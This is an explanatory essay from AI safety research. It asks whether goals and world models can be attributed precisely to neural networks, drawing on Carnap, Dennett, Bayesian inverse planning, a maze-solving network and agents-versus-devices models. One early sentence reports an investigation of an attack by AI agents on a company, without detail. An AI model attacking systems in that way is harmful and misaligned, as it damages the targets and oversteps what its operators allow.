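# Can intuitive attributions of goals and world models to neural networks be made mathematically precise?

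## What it means to say that a network has a goal or models the world

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People who build and study these programs often describe them in psychological terms, saying that a network wants something, is trying to do something, or has a model of the world. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, ask whether such statements can have an exact meaning. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair describes the aim as a mathematical formulation of what it is for something to be an agent, and lists among the open problems how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent.

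*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of attributing goals to a network. The network steers a mouse through mazes on a grid. In every training maze, a piece of cheese lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner instead. The researchers describe the network as pursuing more than one goal, with the layout of the maze determining which.

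The best-known statement about world models comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that a large network trained to predict the next word of a text "is learning a world model". Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts his claim with the views of the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who reject it. The sceptics argue that language models succeed largely by approximate retrieval from an enormous store of memorised text. Both sides are looking at the same outputs, so more outputs of the same kind are unlikely to settle the dispute until they agree on what a world model is.

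The question also comes up outside research papers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face. METR's investigators had to judge what the agents were trying to do.

From here on, an *attribution* is an observer's statement that a system has a certain goal, belief or world model. A *criterion* is a mathematical condition on a system, with or without its surroundings, that determines whether or to what degree an attribution is correct.

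### Networks, policies and decision processes

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. A simple layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of numbers that mixes the inputs, b is a list of numbers to add, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to h, and so on until the output. The numbers in W and b are the network's parameters. Training starts them at random values and repeatedly nudges them in whatever direction improves the output on examples. After training they normally stay fixed. The intermediate numbers h are the *activations*, which change with every input.

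The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Mini and colleagues count 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, arranged as 128 grids of 16 × 16, and none of the parameters or activations is labeled with what it represents.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for some results, and changes its parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the maze, a state consists of the walls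 and the positions of the mouse and cheese, and an action is a step in some direction.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. If the system sees the whole state, the policy is a function π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

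Often the system cannot see the whole state. A mouse that saw only the squares next to it would be in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a rule O(o | s′, a) for the probability of each observation o. The policy must then work from the history of observations and actions. An ideal reasoner would condense that history into a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each step:

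b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts the state after the action, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using what the reasoner then observes. All of this assumes a clean boundary between the system and its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts a similar loop of actions, observations and rewards with the situation of a real agent, which is part of the environment it acts on.

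Researchers represent a goal as a *utility function* U, which gives each outcome a number. An agent with utility function U picks the policy with the highest expected utility, Σ P(outcome | policy) · U(outcome). For "reach the cheese", U could be 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not. Doubling U or adding 3 to it doesn't change the agent's choices, so the units are arbitrary. U is different from the reward R, which is part of how the network was trained. It is an open question whether the trained network has a goal and, if so, whether that goal resembles the reward.

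### Three questions about an attribution

What leads people to make an attribution, when it is correct, and what it is useful for are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An observer who has watched only training mazes, where the mouse repeatedly reaches the cheese, might conclude that the network wants cheese. The mouse's successes explain why the observer makes this attribution. The attribution is also useful while the cheese stays near the corner, because it predicts where the mouse will end up. Neither point makes it correct. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's behaviour fits the attribution only sometimes. Even if it always did, we would still need to say what counts as *wanting* cheese, a question that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises about a similar mouse.

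In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. He called it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair it. He observed that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, but most useful for things whose structure is "very incompletely known".

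McCarthy also asked why anyone with a complete listing of a program should ascribe beliefs to it. His reasons included that the program's current state may be hard to observe, that simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and that ascribing beliefs may support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. These reasons carry over to neural networks fairly well. He also expected the beliefs and goals that people ascribe to be close to the structure the designer had in mind, which would help in finding faults. This reason does not carry over, because nobody designed the inner workings of the maze network, so there is no original intention to check an attribution against.

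Some accounts deliberately connect whether an attribution is useful with whether it is correct, which McCarthy kept separate. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats a system as having agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and that it adapts robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an attribution is true largely because it predicts behavior successfully. Connecting usefulness to truth in this way is a substantive position that needs an argument.

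### Carnap's method for making a concept exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides this process into two steps. One first clarifies the old concept informally, for example by describing cases in which it clearly does or does not apply, and then states explicit rules for using the new concept.

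Carnap set out four requirements for the new concept in 1950. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) discuss three of them in detail in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*. *Similarity* means that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. *Exactness* means that the concept has precise rules of use that tie it to other scientific concepts. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept supports many general statements (empirical laws or, for a concept of logic, theorems). *Simplicity*, the least important requirement, is used to choose between candidates that meet the other three about equally well.

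Carnap's example was the concept of fish. In ordinary speech, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, Piscis, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. The new concept excludes whales, but zoologists accepted this because the remaining animals have far more in common, so more general statements are true of them.

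A second example shows how an ambiguous word can cause problems until it is made precise. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. The philosopher Carl Hempel found that a few plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, the problem arose because "confirms" has two meanings. It can mean that H is likely given E, which is formalized as P(H | E) > t for some threshold t, or that E adds support to H, which is formalized as P(H | E) > P(H). Some of the principles hold for the first meaning and others for the second, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows once the two meanings are separated.

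"World model" also seems to have several meanings. A review by Ding and colleagues, discussed in *Active Inference* (2026), distinguishes internal representations of how the external world works from systems that predict its future states. Mitchell mentions a still narrower usage in reinforcement learning, where a world model is a learned system that predicts the next state from the current state and action, in effect an estimate of T. She also reports that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest is a stored list of answers. Next comes a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun, and then a clockwork model, which can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a gravitational simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Two people can disagree about whether a network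 has a world model simply because they have different levels of this ranking in mind.

How exact to make a criterion is a separate choice. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, explains Carnap's progression from classifying ("warm") to comparing ("warmer than") to measuring (temperature). A criterion for goals could likewise give a yes or no, a ranking, or a number for *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour or mechanism is organised around bringing about some outcome. Carnap warned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version, and goals and beliefs could be among them.

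The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise because the language used to state them is vague. His reply is strongest when the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one. Someone who asks what an AI agent is trying to do usually wants to know what it will do next, so using a formula that predicts this does not change the subject in any way that matters to them.

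Carnap's requirements allow several explications of one concept to coexist for different purposes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses the requirements this way, to compare rival definitions of intelligence without claiming that one is the correct one.

### What a criterion has to do

Applied to goals and world models, the requirements ask that a criterion fit the clear cases, exclude something, be checkable, and support prediction.

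Carnap's similarity requirement is that a criterion should fit the clear cases. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call it overgeneration when a criterion covers too much and undergeneration when it covers too little. Which cases are clear depends somewhat on whose usage one starts from. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers apply "agency" under much looser conditions than people apply to humans. A criterion can also be acceptable despite a surprising verdict. The zoologists' concept Piscis excludes whales, which the everyday word "fish" had included, but it gave them better generalisations. A criterion that overrules a clear case should bring a similar benefit. Dutilh Novaes and Reck also argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension, because people could learn nothing from a new concept that matched the old one perfectly.

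A *trivial criterion* is one that all or nearly all systems satisfy. McCarthy held that an ascription conveys information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. If everything has a goal, we learn nothing about a particular network by being told that it has one.

A criterion can be exact but impossible to check, as one of Justus's examples from ecology shows. On one definition, an ecological community is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a community that starts within δ of its equilibrium stays within ε of it for all later time. This is exact, but no ecologist can observe a community for all later time. Another definition measures stability as the average total biomass divided by its standard deviation, which ecologists can calculate from samples. To study a neural network, an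 investigator can run it on chosen inputs, train a *probe* (a simple, usually linear function that reads a chosen fact off the activations), or make an *intervention* (a deliberate change to the activations, the mechanism or the environment, to see what else changes). A criterion that refers to a system's behaviour in every possible environment can't be fully checked in these ways, because no investigator can test every environment.

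Fruitfulness here means usefulness for prediction. Mini and colleagues say they study goals because someone who understands a system's goals should be better able to predict what it does in situations that were not in its training.

### Five test cases

Altair keeps a list of examples that any theory of agents should be able to classify, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, biological evolution and the entire universe. The criteria in later sections can be tested in the same way on the following five examples, which range from plainly inert to hotly disputed.

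- A stone lies on a hillside, and if someone pushes it, it rolls until something stops it.
- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room rises above it.
- A lookup table plays tic-tac-toe perfectly by storing a best move for each of the few thousand positions that can arise, and does nothing except find the current position and return the stored move.
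- The maze network of Mini and colleagues steers sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be.
- A language model acts as an agent when a surrounding program carries out the commands in the text it produces, such as running code or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to it as further text, for many steps in a row.

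## The argument that human understanding implies a mathematical account

People naturally talk about what a thermostat, a maze-solving network or a language model is trying to do, even though the three have little in common physically. Some researchers in agent foundations take this as evidence that a mathematical account of goals and world models is possible. They argue that if people can understand a system by attributing goals and a world model to it, the system must have some structure that makes the attribution work, and mathematics should be able to describe that structure.

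John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, states the argument most plainly in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. One of his starting points was the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But the models they write down are dynamical systems, meaning equations for how quantities inside the cell change over time.

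Wentworth's example is how the bacterium finds sugar. At such a small scale, its measurements of sugar are very noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they sense sugar and lose them at a regular rate. If the concentration stays high, an adaptation mechanism brings the number of phosphate groups back to baseline. The number therefore stays high only while sugar is increasing, and low only while it is decreasing. The bacterium keeps swimming when the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This is enough for a tray of bacteria to converge on a sugar cube.

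This chemical description doesn't include a goal. Wentworth says nobody has a good way to work out from such a low-level description what the bacterium is trying to do or how it models the world. He sees the same problem in neural networks, which contain far too many numbers for a person to follow but still give people the impression that they are trying to do something. He argues that this impression must come from somewhere: "If it's understandable intuitively, it's going to be understandable mathematically."

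### The premises

Wentworth does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. People recognise goals and world models in systems that differ greatly in material and construction.
2. The predictions people make on this basis are often correct.
3. Such predictions could not keep succeeding unless the systems had some regularity.
4. Mathematics can state any such regularity.

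If all four are true, there is a mathematical account of whatever people are recognising.

Matt MacDermott reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, he says that agency seems like "the sort of thing you can get a nice mathematical formalism for". He offers this as an a priori impression, and adds that few people have spent much time trying, so there is not much evidence that it is impossible. He argues for the research on the grounds that most scenarios of misaligned AI involve agents pursuing goals that people would prefer they didn't pursue, existing formalisms of agency do little to help with those scenarios, and better formalisms seem within reach. He expects the last claim to be the most controversial.

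Altair's *Agent foundations* explains why the method should be mathematical. Altair considers agency to be substrate-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what a system is made of, so researchers can study it without experimenting on any particular material. Altair compares this to computation, where people designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had built machines that could run them. Altair concedes that researchers are not yet sure *which* substrate-independent thing they are studying.

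A commenter on Altair's essay objects that computation may be a special case. People have an intuitive grasp of many things, and theorists have formalised only some of them well, so anyone who compares agency with computation is assuming that agency is one of those. Another commenter responds with a list of concepts that came largely from reasoning, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. Both commenters chose their examples, so neither gives much idea of how often such attempts succeed. Agency may also require several unrelated theories instead of one.

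Wentworth's work on financial markets illustrates a different difficulty. No trader can reliably extract money from an ideal market, and coherence theorems appear to imply that any system that can't be exploited in this way maximises expected utility. Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and found that economists had already shown that even an ideal market need not have one. Suppose the traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap the two stocks at one to one or at two to one, depending on which trades happened in between, because those trades determined whether the traders who favour Apple or those who favour Google became richer. No single utility function over the holdings gives both exchange rates.

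Wentworth concludes that the theorems need revision, because they tacitly assume that preferences do not depend on how a system reached its present state. He may be right, but someone else could conclude from the same result that a market is not an agent and that the intuition was mistaken. If we always blame the mathematics for a mismatch and never the intuition, no result could count against the argument.

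### Seeing goals in moving shapes

Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise, much of it from people watching simple shapes move. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes with three cardboard shapes: a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The only other object was a rectangle, part of which could open and close like a door.

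Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in the film. All but one described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. The remaining woman wrote about triangles entering and leaving a rectangle, but she was calling the large triangle "he" by the end of her report.

Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of them used words such as "aggressive" or "bully". Half of them explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. A further 44 women watched the film in reverse. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioners, and in another, a husband and wife argue over a child.

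These interpretations depended on features of the movement that Heider and Simmel could identify. The door never moved unless one of the shapes was touching it, so viewers always saw the shape as moving the door. When shapes moved one behind the other, viewers saw a chase if they took the shape behind to be the source of the movement, and saw the shape in front leading the others if they took that one to be the source.

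Heider and Simmel studied what causes these interpretations and deliberately left aside whether they are correct. But they used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. This helps the argument somewhat, since it suggests that talk of goals can compactly describe real patterns of movement.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) argues from experiments with babies that years of watching people are not the only reason adults see goals in moving shapes. The original study, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), tested whether infants expect a moving figure to act rationally. The infants in this line of research watched an animated ball repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters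 then removed the obstacle and showed the ball either jumping as before or going straight to the other ball.

Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Once the obstacle was gone, infants aged 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. They did not do this when the obstacle had been behind the ball from the start, where jumping achieved nothing. The infants seem to have expected the ball to take an efficient route to its goal, and to change its route when the obstacle disappeared.

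Another experiment tested whether infants could infer a goal they never saw achieved. A small ball passed through a gap too narrow for the large ball following it, so the large ball went around. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They had apparently inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

Csibra explains these results with a scheme that connects an action, the physical surroundings and an end state. The end state counts as the goal if the action is an efficient way to reach it in those surroundings. An observer who knows the surroundings can predict the action from the goal or infer the goal from the action. The infant can do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to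 why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." A criterion for goals could therefore fit much of what people recognise without being a theory of wanting, but it would have to take obstacles into account, because people do when they judge goals.

### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions to take. An observer sees the actions and has to work backwards. For a known environment, Bayes' rule gives

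P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal).

The prior P(goal) is how likely the observer considered each goal before seeing the agent act. The likelihood P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with that goal. Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihood by treating the task as a Markov decision process in which every step has a small cost until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), where cost is the expected total cost if it starts with that action. When β is large, the agent nearly always chooses the action with the lowest cost, and when β is zero, it chooses at random.

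In a simplified example, a mouse stands in the middle of the bottom row of an empty 3 × 3 grid. There is cheese in the top-left corner, and an observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to be heading for the cheese or for the top-right corner. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and β is 1. The cost of a move is the total number of steps to the goal if the mouse makes that move and then takes the shortest path.

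The mouse first moves up, to the centre of the grid. This is equally probable for both goals, so the observer's probabilities remain at ½ each. It then moves left. A mouse heading for the cheese could reach it in 2 steps by starting left or up, but would need 4 if it started right or down. The probability that it moves left is therefore

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.44.

If the mouse is heading for the top-right corner, moving left is one of the two 4-step options, so its probability is e⁻⁴ divided by the same sum, or about 0.06. The probability that the mouse is heading for the cheese is therefore now 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06), or about 0.88.

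This result depends on β and the observer's starting probabilities. With β = 2 it would be 0.98, because a more reliable mouse is less likely to move left by accident. An observer who had watched only training mazes might have started with a probability of 0.9 for the corner and, with the original β, would now give the cheese only about 0.45.

The model can also predict what happens next by averaging over the goals:

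P(next action | actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) · P(goal | actions), summed over goals.

In the example with equal priors, the mouse next moves up with probability 0.79 if it is heading for the cheese and 0.47 if it is heading for the corner. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two goals, 0.88 and 0.12, gives a probability of about 0.75 that the mouse moves up and reaches the cheese. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already used an earlier version of the model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict actions in new situations and after changes to the environment.

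### How well the model matches people's judgments

Baker and colleagues tested the 2009 model by showing people a small circle moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. Three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 such animations, each paused partway through, and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the circle had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and judged which of two routes the circle would take from a new starting place.

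The researchers compared these ratings with three versions of the model and with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards. The table gives the average correlations, cross-validated so that the more complex versions don't benefit from overfitting.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
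| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the circle last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model's best correlations are very high, but so are some of the simple rule's, which involves no reasoning about a whole path. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.96 for the rule and 0.97 for the best version of the model. Most paths in that experiment led fairly directly to one goal, so all the methods gave similar answers.

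The cases in which the circle went around a wall with a gap in it are more informative. At one point, its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. But an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Under the simple rule, the two goals were about equally likely, because the rule ignores everything before the last step. Here people do seem to consider what the circle would have done if it had a different goal, as the infants seemed to do with the jumping ball.

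The version of the model with changing goals fitted people's judgements best in the first two experiments, and the version with subgoals fitted best in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen in a given setting. They found that, in each experiment, the version that best fitted people's judgements also gave the animations the highest probability.

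### From the observer to the system

All these correlations compare the model with people's judgments, not those judgments with the truth about the circle, which was a moving dot on a screen. The experimenters also told participants in the first experiment that they were watching intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, so whether the circle had a goal was never in question. The results are strong evidence about how people attribute goals, but a mathematical model of how people do this does not yet give a criterion for whether a system has the goal they attribute to it.

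The stone from the test cases shows the gap. Suppose we apply Bayes' rule to a stone rolling down a hillside, with the foot and the top of the hill as the possible goals. As the stone rolls, the probability that its goal is the foot approaches 1, because the formula divides all the probability among the listed goals and "no goal" isn't one of them. Baker and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a model with an extra level that would compare intentional explanations of a movement with explanations suited to inanimate objects. That would help with the stone. But if they judged this model by its agreement with people, it would also have to agree with the viewers who saw a cardboard triangle as a bully.

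The cardboard triangle is a problem for the third premise too. A viewer who thinks the large triangle is chasing the disc could probably predict the next second of the film well. The regularity behind that success comes from the people who moved the cardboard, who presumably had something like a chase in mind. The triangle would not go around a new obstacle unless somebody moved it. The third premise therefore has to allow for regularities that come from outside the system. This matters for language models because their training text comes largely from people with goals. When a model's text seems purposeful, some of its regularity could come from those people.

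A mathematical function could also satisfy the fourth premise without explaining anything. Suppose someone trains a network to reproduce perfectly millions of human verdicts about which systems have goals. The network is a function with an exact value for every parameter, and it would classify the thermostat, the maze network and the cardboard triangle as people do. But it would not show what the systems with goals have in common, or whether people are right about any of them, and it might be as hard to understand as the networks it was meant to explain. Psychologists face a less extreme version of this choice. Baker (2008) contrasts models that work upwards from cues in the movement with models based on a theory of what agents do, and considers the second kind a potentially deeper account. Wentworth's argument needs something like the second kind, because knowing only that some function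 matches human verdicts doesn't help us understand a network.

A defender of the argument can reply that successful prediction needs a different explanation from agreement. When 35 out of 36 people describe a triangle as aggressive, a shared habit of perception is enough to explain it. But suppose someone who knows only that *E. coli* "looks for sugar" correctly predicts where the bacteria will gather in an unfamiliar tray. A shared habit can't explain this, because the observer's habits don't affect where the bacteria go. Something about the bacteria must allow a three-word description to predict much of what a long biochemical one would. Similarly, if the verdicts of the network trained on human verdicts led to good predictions, that success would also need explaining.

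This reply seems right to me, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the second premise, and the psychological evidence for that premise is weaker than it might appear.

Heider and Simmel did not assess whether people's interpretations were correct, the infant studies measured what surprised the babies, and Baker and colleagues compared people's predictions with a model's. To support the second premise, an experiment would have to compare people's predictions with what a real system goes on to do. It would also need to test them against a rule as simple as "it will keep going the way it was going", because that kind of rule did well in the maze experiments.

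Even where the predictions succeed, the regularity behind them may not be the one people have in mind. The rule "Keep swimming while the sugar increases, otherwise turn at random" also predicts that the bacteria will gather around the cube, without mentioning a goal or a model of the world. Wentworth compares the search for a theory of agency to Newton's work on motion, in which force, mass and acceleration had to be worked out together. But Baker and colleagues suggest that people's everyday understanding of physics may be simpler than the world it describes. People threw and caught things successfully for thousands of years while many of them believed that a moving object needs a continuing push. Their success depended on a regularity that Newton stated mathematically, but his laws contradicted that belief. A mathematical account of what networks do could likewise contradict the everyday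 idea of a goal.

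## The view that a goal is what best predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett holds that attributing a goal to a system is correct to the extent that treating the system as rationally pursuing that goal predicts what it does. The goal doesn't have to match any particular part of the mechanism. On this view, the goal of finding sugar and the rule for swimming and tumbling may both describe something real about *E. coli*.

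### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, the predictor works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for it to be practical, so people mostly use this stance to predict breakdowns, as when they notice the machine isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, the predictor follows the steps of the program and assumes every part works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor also assumes the design is good, and asks which move would be most rational given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information it has.

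The intentional stance takes the least work but gives the least reliable predictions, because a flaw in the program is enough to make them wrong. But Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent. People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese without having studied experiments on mice in mazes.

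Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires, because someone who prefers to speak of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. He also held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it, and that the choice of strategy is pragmatic.

Dennett notes that when a prediction about a person fails, we usually suppose that they hadn't heard something or wanted something else, and only later doubt that they are rational. An observer who could make such adjustments without limit could reconcile any behaviour with any goal, so the view needs some way of penalising them.

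### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots in ten rows, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule is much shorter, and if a few dots break the rule, stating the rule and then listing the exceptions is still shorter.

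Information theory gives the size of the saving. If each dot breaks the rule with probability p, an efficient list of exceptions needs on average H(p) bits per dot, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If 1% of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If 25% are wrong, it takes about 730, so the pattern still saves about 170 bits, minus the few needed to state the rule. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, and the rule is useless. Before subtracting the bits for the rule, the saving is 1 − H(p) bits per dot, where p is the fraction of wrong dots and H is the binary entropy. The same expression will appear in a measure of goals.

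Dennett argues that transmitting only a name for the whole picture, such as "F", would not save bits in general. A naming system has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so the names would need up to 900 bits. Similarly, an observer who invents a goal to fit one stretch of behaviour has not found a pattern if specifying the goal takes as long as listing the behaviour.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to show how beliefs can be attributed to a pattern of cells. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. In principle, someone could build a computer in this grid from about 10¹³ cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knew the rule could predict every cell perfectly by updating trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps,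 while one who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict much of the future by looking for a good move.

This observer would also need a scheme for reading groups of cells as chess moves, and with a complicated enough scheme, the observer could find chess almost anywhere. Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, therefore proposes looking at how complex the interpretation is. If a system really has the pattern, a short program can translate its states into the pattern.

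Dennett's criterion allows several patterns to be real in the same data. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman named Ella will do. They attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to her, and sometimes bet differently even on important matters. Each wins some of the bets on which they differ, with no pattern that either could use to improve. If both do much better than chance over the long run, then on Dennett's view there is no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He doesn't consider all attributions equally good, because someone who used astrology to place the bets would not get rich.

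### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation for systems that receive inputs and return outputs. A *device* hypothesis describes the system directly, as a function from what has happened so far to probabilities for the next output. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a utility function and predicts that the system will usually choose the actions that maximise it. The paper leaves out the design stance.

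The earlier use of Bayes' rule on a rolling stone went wrong because every hypothesis was a goal. Adding devices removes that problem. The observer gives each device d a prior weight w(d) and computes how probable all the devices together make the observed outputs:

M_device = Σ w(d) · P(outputs | inputs, d).

M_agent is the same kind of sum over utility functions. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

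P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

This is close to Dennett's criterion, because the class that gives the behaviour a higher probability also gives it a shorter description. An efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits for an event of probability P.

Three of Dennett's examples show how describing a system by its goal should compare with describing its mechanism. A falling stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path, so physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It can play well without searching ahead, but a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. By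 this reasoning, the lookup table for tic-tac-toe is an agent too, because listing its few thousand stored moves takes much longer than stating its goal. People who find that absurd are probably thinking of goals as something inside the mechanism.

The priors cause more trouble. In the most general version, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). Some of those programs contain a general planner together with a goal. Every agent therefore also appears among the devices, as a program that is longer by the length of the planner, and observed behaviour can raise the odds in favour of "agent" only up to a limit set by that length. A different prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run, weakens this effect. It can also create the opposite bias, because the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning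 takes, and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, giving a utility function the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), but they give no reason for that exact factor.

The experiments use a much smaller set of hypotheses. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts. The device model gives each move a probability of ¼ the first time the triangle is in a context. If the triangle has made the same move all n times it has been in that context, the model gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle is an agent, it knows the map, wants to reach one of the balloons, and makes a mistake with some fixed probability. The agent model averages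 over possible values of that probability.

The table gives −ln P for each description, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower value means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
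| Set off for one balloon, then turned to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

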